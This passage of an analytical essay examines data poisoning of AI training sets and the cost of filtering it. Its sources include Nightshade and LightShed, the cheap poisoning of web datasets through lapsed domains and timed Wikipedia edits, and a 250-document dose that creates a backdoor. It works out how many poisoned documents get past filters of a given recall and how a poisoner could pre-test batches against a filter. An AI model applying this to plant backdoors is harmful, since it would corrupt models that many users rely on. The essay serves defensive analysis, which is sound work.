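| LightShed | Nightshade | 99.98% | 0% | Too high to estimate |

The other filters looked for anything odd, whereas LightShed was trained to recognise Nightshade's changes. A false-rejection rate of zero in a test may not hold for the whole web. If LightShed wrongly flagged one clean picture in 10,000, it would wrongly flag 100,000 in a collection of a billion. But these mistakes should do less harm than usual, because LightShed removes the poison and keeps the picture. A clean picture that it flagged by mistake could stay in the training data, perhaps slightly altered. Hosts have no similar defence, because they cannot turn a cuckoo's egg into one of their own.

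*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) helps explain why detection is so easy. The changes that Glaze and Nightshade make are hard to see but follow regular patterns. Artists who use both tools on one picture for extra protection make those patterns easier to detect. Drongos are hard to fool because each female's eggs look different from other females' eggs. Here the poisoners would benefit from such variety, but they all use the same two programs.

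A developer may not need a specialised detector. Pleimling and colleagues found that ordinary image-editing models could remove a wide range of protections without any information about how the protections worked. The models did better than LightShed on pictures protected with Mist, another tool for artists. More capable models removed protections more effectively, and the researchers tried and failed to design one that would survive.

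LightShed's creators presented it as a warning to artists. One of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, told the University of Cambridge that it was "a chance to co-evolve defenses". The teams behind Glaze and Nightshade have made no obvious reply. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, advertises version 2.2 for its support of new graphics cards and doesn't mention LightShed. The newest release on the Nightshade (2024) download page is a bug fix from April 2024. This looks more like lag than equilibrium, since the poisoners have good reason to make their poison harder to detect. The lag matters only if AI developers use filters like LightShed, and there is no public record of how many do.

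### How easily a stranger can change a dataset

Poisoning experiments usually assume that the attacker can get documents into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten public datasets. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the pictures separately. If the registration of a website's domain lapses, whoever registers it next controls what later users download from it.

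At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed sites and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such sites but served no pictures from them. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time.

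Developers usually obtain Wikipedia as periodic snapshots. Editors tend to remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when it is taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English articles, although account bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that. In the other languages they examined, the median estimate was 8.2%.

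In response, the maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes that let users check their downloads, and the most popular download program gained an option to do so. Yet three large datasets published after the first version of the paper had no such protection. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended delaying the release of each snapshot so that editors could correct it first. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

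### Checking where data came from

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the maintainer publishes the hash of each picture, a user can discard every download whose hash doesn't match. This is like an acceptance threshold of zero, since the smallest difference leads to rejection.

Checking pictures against their original hashes stops anyone from swapping them unnoticed, but it also rejects many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018 with what was online at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still there, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the surviving pictures. Most of those had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its images. A looser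 kind of hash tolerates small edits, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

Even an exact hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded it. If the picture already contained poison, it passes.

A digital signature identifies the publisher of a piece of content. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anybody can verify it with the matching public key. A cuckoo's egg can evolve to match the pattern on a host's egg, but seeing a digital signature doesn't help anyone forge one. However, a signature doesn't show that the content is harmless. An artist could truthfully sign a picture treated with Nightshade. Most web pages also have no such signature, so a developer who rejected everything unsigned would have little left to train on.

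Developers can also rely on expert-maintained collections, but these contain errors too. In *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases*, Dumitras and Pop describe a gut bacterium that a major genetic database assigned to the wrong group around 2012. Other databases copied the mistake, and one public site still had the outdated classification in April 2026. Nobody knows whether these databases would detect a deliberately altered entry.

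The bacterium is also a reason to be wary of trusting a claim because several sources agree. Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible defence, which is to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would make poisoning harder, but agreement is weak evidence if the sources copied one another.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can examine a filter properly only if its developer publishes it. Graf and colleagues could measure how Olmo 3's pipeline treats planted comments because its tools are public. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found that most developers reveal less.

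A developer that announces it has filtered its training data may have done so for reasons other than stopping poisoning. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to make the model less useful to hackers. Such a filter would let through a poisoned document about cooking, so its success is not evidence of protection against poisoning.

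Developers also have a reason to keep a poison filter's error rates secret, because a poisoner who knew its recall could work out how many documents to plant. But secrecy prevents customers and regulators from finding out whether the filter works, or whose writing it throws away.

### What nobody outside can count

Nobody knows what share of commercial training data is poisoned. Download figures for Nightshade don't show how many poisoned pictures people posted, how many of those a crawler collected or how many survived filtering. Even a developer with full access to the data would struggle to measure the share. In the training data for the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. At that rate, an inspector would need a random sample of about 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing even one poisoned document, and would then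 have to recognise it.

A developer can estimate recall more easily, by planting harmless test documents and counting how many the filter removes, much as ornithologists put model eggs in nests. The result applies only to poison that resembles the test documents, just as warblers that throw out a bright blue egg may keep one that closely matches their own. False rejections are simpler to measure, because a random sample of rejected documents should contain mostly clean ones.

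Successful attacks are the hardest to count. When a warbler accepts a cuckoo's egg, anyone who visits the nest two weeks later can see the cuckoo chick. But a backdoor may stay hidden until somebody uses the trigger, and a slight bias towards one company may never be noticed. Most known cases therefore involve poisoners who wanted publicity or were careless.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for websites whose owners and pictures had both changed. They found only a company showing advertisements on a lapsed site. Their search would have missed a poisoner who had owned the website from the start.

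## The rejection threshold applied to a training set

The reed warbler's payoffs come from counts of eggs in nests. Nobody has comparable counts for a commercial training set, so the calculation below is an illustration, and its inputs are invented unless a source is named. The main sourced input is the dose of 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

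### A billion documents, 250 of them poisoned

Suppose a training set holds one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter removes on average 99% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It would then remove an average of 247.5 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, or about 40,000 clean documents for each poisoned one.

Write h for the harm that one surviving poisoned document does and v for the value of one clean document. If p is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-rejection rate, the filter prevents an average of pRh of harm per document screened and destroys (1 − p)Fv of value. It is worth using when

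h/v > F(1 − p) / (Rp)

The right-hand side is about 40,400 here, so the filter is worth using only if a poisoned document does more harm than 40,400 clean documents do good. This condition is the birds' critical-rate formula rearranged, with Fv as C and Rh as B. If a clean document is worth a tenth of a cent, the filter breaks even when the 250 poisoned documents would together do about $10,000 of harm.

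Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the same arithmetic to software that looks for intruders in a computer network. In the paper's example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion record could wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 100,000. Poisoned documents are 80 times rarer in the billion-document example, so for half of the rejected documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly reject only one clean document in four million.

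False alarms do more harm in intrusion detection, the case Axelsson studied, because a person has to investigate each one and soon stops believing them. A data filter can discard 10 million documents without anyone reading them, and each mistake loses only the value of that document. A ratio of 40,000 false alarms to one real detection could therefore be acceptable in a filter, though it would make an intrusion alarm useless.

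A filter with similar skill can look far better in a published test. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that compares each training picture with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. In tests on 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned to make a model misclassify one chosen image, the filter found at least 480 of the poisoned pictures and discarded less than 2% of the data. It therefore lost at most about 520 clean pictures, roughly one for each poisoned picture it found. These error rates imply a d′ of about 4, and in the billion-document set they would mean discarding about 44,000 clean documents for each poisoned one removed.

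The operator can also move the threshold. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, a recall of 99% and a false-rejection rate of 1% imply that the curves' means are 4.65 standard deviations apart (d′ = 4.65). When the harm of a poisoned document relative to the value of a clean one makes this setting no better than not filtering, the best threshold is more tolerant. It catches 91% of the poison and removes about 460,000 clean documents instead of 10 million. An operator in that position should therefore relax the filter rather than abandon it. The exact saving is uncertain because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where real scores may behave differently.

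### Replacing harm per document with a dose

The break-even ratio holds only if every surviving poisoned document does the same harm. But a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few. If a poisoner planted only 250, the relaxed filter would let through about 23, and the attack would almost certainly fail.

A poisoner who expects a filter will plant more. Write T for the dose. If the filter catches each document independently, a share 1 − R survives, so the poisoner has to plant about

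T / (1 − R)

If T is 250, a poisoner must insert 2,500 documents to get 250 past a filter with 90% recall, and 25,000 at 99% recall. The relaxed filter, with 91% recall, would require only about 2,800. Harm per document therefore favours the relaxed threshold, but a poisoner who can respond to the filter is a reason to keep the threshold strict.

These numbers are averages, so a poisoner who planted 25,000 documents against the stricter filter would have about an even chance of getting 250 through, and would need about 27,700 for a 95% chance.

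The formula fails when the poisoned documents resemble one another. If all 250 share the feature the filter responds to, they pass or fail together. At 99% recall, an average of 2.5 still survive, but that average now comes from a 1% chance that all 250 do. If each document passed or failed independently, the chance of all 250 surviving would be practically zero. With 69 different batches, or 17,250 documents, the poisoner would have an even chance of getting at least one batch through.

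A poisoner with a copy of the filter could test batches in private and publish only one that passes. About one batch in 100 does, so the attack would need 250 documents instead of 25,000. The filter would catch none of the published poison, even though its recall on poison in general would still be 99%. Draganov and colleagues came close to this when they screened their poison with an AI judge before testing it against a similar judge.

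Most pipelines remove duplicates, which stops a poisoner from planting 250 copies of one text. But documents with quite different wording can still share the feature that gets them past the filter.

### When an attack stops paying

Let c be the cost of planting one document and G the poisoner's gain from a successful attack. If the filter catches documents independently, an attack costs cT/(1 − R), so it stops paying when recall reaches

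R = 1 − cT/G

If a document costs $1 to plant and success is worth $10,000, the required recall is 97.5%. The poisoner would then have to plant 10,000 documents, which would use up the whole gain.

The number of clean documents lost at that recall depends on how well the filter separates them from poisoned ones. The table assumes that the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, with a dose of 250 poisoned documents and a cost of $1 per document.

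| Poisoner's gain | Recall needed | False rejections, d′ = 4 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% | 0.04% | 1% | 9% |
| $10,000 | 97.5% | 2% | 15% | 48% |
| $100,000 | 99.75% | 12% | 42% | 79% |

A filter whose recall is below the required level achieves nothing against a single poisoner who knows that recall. At 90% recall, the poisoner in the middle row spends $2,500, still succeeds and makes a $7,500 profit, while the operator has thrown away clean documents. A warbler, by contrast, can save a brood whenever it ejects a cuckoo's egg, even if cuckoos keep coming. Real poisoners differ in how much they stand to gain, so a weaker filter would still deter some of them.

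To find where filtering costs too much, the operator has to put a price on the lost data. Under the earlier illustrative formula, D^(−0.3), discarding 2%, 15% or 48% of the clean documents without replacing them raises a model's removable error by 0.6%, 5.0% or 22%. Suppose that each 1% increase in this error costs the operator $1 million, that a successful attack would cost $3 million, and that an attack is certain unless the filter deters it. Deterring the poisoner in the middle row then costs $0.6 million at a d′ of 4 and $5 million at a d′ of 3.

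The operator loses as much by filtering as by accepting the attack when the false-rejection rate is about 9%, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.3. If the filter's d′ is lower, the operator would lose less by accepting the attack, or could look for a different defence, such as testing the finished model. The break-even d′ is lower for an operator with spare text to replace what it discards, and higher for one whose false rejections fall mostly on a scarce language.

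One filter in Han and colleagues' experiments had clearly passed this point. It was the only one that reduced the success of backdoor attacks significantly more than their own filter did, but it discarded so much data that the trained model's accuracy fell below 50%.

A price of $1 per document may also be too high. At the prices Carlini and colleagues reported for lapsed websites, an attacker could gain control of pictures for about 0.15 cents each. If text were as cheap, the recall needed to deter a $10,000 attack would be 99.996%, and even a filter with a d′ of 4 would have to discard 48% of the clean documents. But the poisoner might run out of cheap places to plant documents before reaching the 6.7 million needed to defeat that filter. Lapsed websites hosted only about 2.9 million of the pictures in LAION-400M.

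The deterrence condition also assumes that the poisoner wants to make a profit. Poison Fountain's supporters want to damage AI models and might carry on at a loss.

### The attack rate that leaves an operator indifferent

If a filter deters every poisoner, it discards only clean documents. The operator would then do better to switch it off, and attacks would become worthwhile again.

Let C be what filtering loses in a training run that nobody attacks, and B what it gains in one that somebody does. If a share q of runs is attacked, filtering and not filtering do equally well when qB = (1 − q)C, or

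q = C / (C + B)

This is the warbler's critical rate, applied to a whole training run instead of a nest. In the example with a d′ of 4, C is $0.6 million and B is $2.4 million ($3 million minus $0.6 million), so the operator breaks even on filtering when poisoners attack 20% of runs. At a d′ of 3, filtering costs more than the attack would, so no attack rate justifies it.

An attack needs only 250 documents to succeed when the filter is off, so the poisoner is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the operator filters in 97.5% of runs. At the balance point, where both sides are indifferent, poisoners attack one run in five, but only 0.5% of all runs end in a successful attack.

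Economists call this an inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) analyses a version in which an inspector pays k to inspect and earns r for catching a criminal. The crime rate settles at k/r, which equals C/(C + B) when C = k and B = r − k. A harsher penalty doesn't change this rate, for the same reason that a higher attack cost didn't change the attack rate in Sagduyu and colleagues' game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) considers inspectors who sometimes miss violations and again finds that both violation and inspection continue at equilibrium.

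In the model of Takasu and colleagues, parasitism settles at the same critical rate, although no cuckoo chooses whether to attack. In the main example, cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, but the paper's "parasitism rate" is about 1.9% because it counts only the eggs laid in accepters' nests. As hosts become more abundant, this rate falls towards zero, while cuckoos still lay in 5% of nests. Similarly, an operator who counted only successful attacks would record a rate of 0.5% and miss most of the attempts.

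The cuckoos and hosts stay at their balance point, whereas crime and inspection keep cycling around theirs. In small populations, chance can end the cycle by eliminating one of the strategies. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that when inspectors are very few and crime starts out rarer than k/r, everyone usually becomes a criminal. Rare crime makes inspection unprofitable, so inspectors give up before crime spreads.

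This should worry anyone who filters data, because a few large developers face many potential poisoners and known attacks are rare. But the inspectors in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model can only copy one another, so inspection never resumes once they have all stopped, whereas a developer can switch a filter back on as long as somebody notices the attacks.

### A base rate nobody can see

Host birds get some evidence of how common parasitism is, such as a cuckoo near the nest or an obviously foreign egg in it. A filter operator rarely gets such clear evidence of how common poisoning is.

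The base rate affects the calculation more than any other input. If the billion documents contained 25,000 poisoned ones instead of 250, the break-even ratio would fall from about 40,400 to about 400. If they contained none, no filter would be worth using. Measuring the filter's error rates more precisely will do little to help an operator decide whether to filter if they cannot tell which of these cases they face.

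*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* suggests handling rare attackers by waiting before responding to a signal. Similarly, a filter operator could remove a source only after several of its documents have been flagged. With 99% recall and 1% false rejections, each flag multiplies the odds that the source is a poisoner by 99. If those odds start at one in four million, they are about one in 40,000 after one flag. The probability that the source is a poisoner reaches 20% after three flags and 96% after four.

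Counting the flags on each website works only if the filter's mistakes are independent. A harmless website written in an unusual dialect could easily collect four flags, all because of the dialect. The poisoner could also spread the poisoned documents over many websites, though each document would then cost more to plant.

### Disguise and contaminated references

d′ is fixed in the deterrence table, but a poisoner can reduce it by disguising the documents better. Suppose the operator sets a threshold for a d′ of 4, so that a $10,000 attack only breaks even. If a new disguise reduces d′ to 3 and the threshold stays the same, recall falls from 97.5% to 83%. The attack then needs about 1,480 documents instead of 10,000, which saves the poisoner about $8,500. Reducing d′ further to 2 would save only another $1,000.

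Poisoners therefore have little reason to improve a disguise that already works, just as selection for better mimicry weakens once hosts accept most cuckoo eggs. But a poisoner can redesign a document as soon as a filter changes, whereas cuckoo eggs take generations to change. Disguise can also weaken the poison, so that a larger dose is needed. In this example, lowering d′ from 4 to 3 would still leave a profit of about $7,000 even if the required dose doubled.

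Checking documents by hand may not help. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks on images. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels.

Many filters learn what normal data look like from reference examples that the operator believes to be clean, but these examples can also contain poison. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) tested the effect of that poison. According to Han and colleagues' summary, five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of their reference examples were poisoned. One did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned picture among 100.

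The chance that a reference set contains poison depends on the base rate. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.025% chance of containing one, and even a sample of a million has only a 22% chance. If 1% of a small fine-tuning dataset were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing poison. A reference set drawn at random from the web is therefore fairly safe if poison is as rare as in the first example, but one drawn from a single trusted source isn't, because a poisoner can target that source.

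*Imprinting as an evolutionary strategy for learning egg recognition in brood parasitism* models why a host might memorise the eggs of its first brood instead of learning from every nest. A filter operator has a similar choice between keeping one reference set and updating it regularly. Later poison can't enter a fixed set, but the set becomes outdated as ordinary writing changes, and any poison it started with remains.

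Han and colleagues' filter uses verified poisoned examples as well as clean ones, so it does not rely on a pure reference set. Even a handful of poisoned examples improved detection substantially, but somebody must already have found them.

### One poisoner, many operators

Unlike a cuckoo's egg, which can hatch in only one nest, a poisoned web page can enter the training data of every developer that collects it. If five developers used equally good filters and the poisoner gained $10,000 from each, the poisoner could earn $50,000 from a single set of documents. Deterring the attack would then require a recall of 99.5% instead of 97.5%, which would raise the false-rejection rate at a d′ of 4 from 2% to 8%.

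The poisoner can also switch to an easier target, as cuckoos in Nagano, in central Japan, have done. About 60 years before Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues published *Modeling the population dynamics of a cuckoo-host association* (1993), the cuckoos' main host was the Siberian meadow bunting, but by the time of the paper they seldom used it. They had switched to the azure-winged magpie, which at first rejected no cuckoo eggs. The paper reports that parasitism of the magpies rose from zero to almost 80% in some areas.

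The attack rate a small developer faces therefore depends mostly on what others do. If most poisoners have many targets, as cowbirds have many hosts, one developer's filter will barely change how many documents they plant. That developer should treat the attack rate as given, as a single warbler does, and filter only if it exceeds the developer's own critical rate.

Filtering also benefits developers that don't do it. If filtering by the largest developers made poisoning not worth the effort, smaller developers could skip it and keep all their clean documents, like accepter birds in a population of rejecters.

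### Secret filters and signed sources as egg signatures

The zitting cisticola's egg types, which Dixit and colleagues studied, are an appealing model for data because they reduce both kinds of error at once. If there are n equally common types, hosts accept only one in n eggs from a parasite that lays at random.

Developers could try to copy this with secret filters that differ from one another. If a poisoned document could pass only one of n equally common filters, a poisoner who targeted one developer without knowing its filter would succeed with probability 1/n. But the poisoner could plant a full dose for every filter, which a cuckoo that lays one type of egg cannot do. The attack would need nT documents, and it would stop being profitable when n reached G/(cT). In the $10,000 example, that means 40 different filters. Six filters, the number of cisticola egg types, would raise the cost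 of the attack only from $250 to $1,500.

A poisoner who doesn't mind which developer's model they corrupt has an even easier task. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* reports that cuckoos seek out nests where the eggs resemble their own. The poisoner doesn't have to seek out a developer with a matching filter, because every developer that crawls the site collects the poisoned page. If the developers between them use all n filters, a dose designed to pass one filter will get through somewhere.

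Secret filters also lack the main advantage of egg signatures. A cisticola's own eggs share a type that most foreign eggs lack, but developers all collect clean documents from the same web, and nothing in those documents identifies which developer will use them. Each secret filter therefore still rejects some clean documents. Running several at once would catch more poison but also discard more clean text. If six filters each wrongly rejected a different 1% of the clean documents, together they would reject 6%.

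Secrecy works better when it doesn't depend on judging the text. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if Wikipedia took its snapshot of each article at a random time over 24 hours, editors would have time to undo malicious edits to 89.5% of articles. By the dose formula, a poisoner who needed 250 edits to survive into the snapshot would have to make about 2,400. Random timing would therefore be nearly as effective as a filter with 90% recall, and it would discard no clean articles. It would be less effective if the poisoner could keep restoring the edits from new accounts.

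Digital signatures are closer to the cisticola's egg types, because they divide documents into clear categories. Too few web pages are signed for an operator to rely on signatures alone, but the operator could accept everything from trusted signers and filter only the rest. If half of the clean documents came from trusted signers, a filter with a 15% false-rejection rate would remove 7.5% of the clean data. The poisoner would then do best to become a trusted signer, because its documents would no longer be filtered.

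A signature can make poisoning expensive because it links all of a publisher's documents, which lets operators combine the evidence against them. If a trusted identity costs $1,000 to build, and operators block each one after 25 poisoned documents, planting 250 would take ten identities. At $1 per document, the total would be $10,250, more than the attack is worth, even if filters caught none of the documents. Requiring a trusted identity would also shut out honest writers who are new or can't afford to build a reputation, so false rejections would fall mostly on them.
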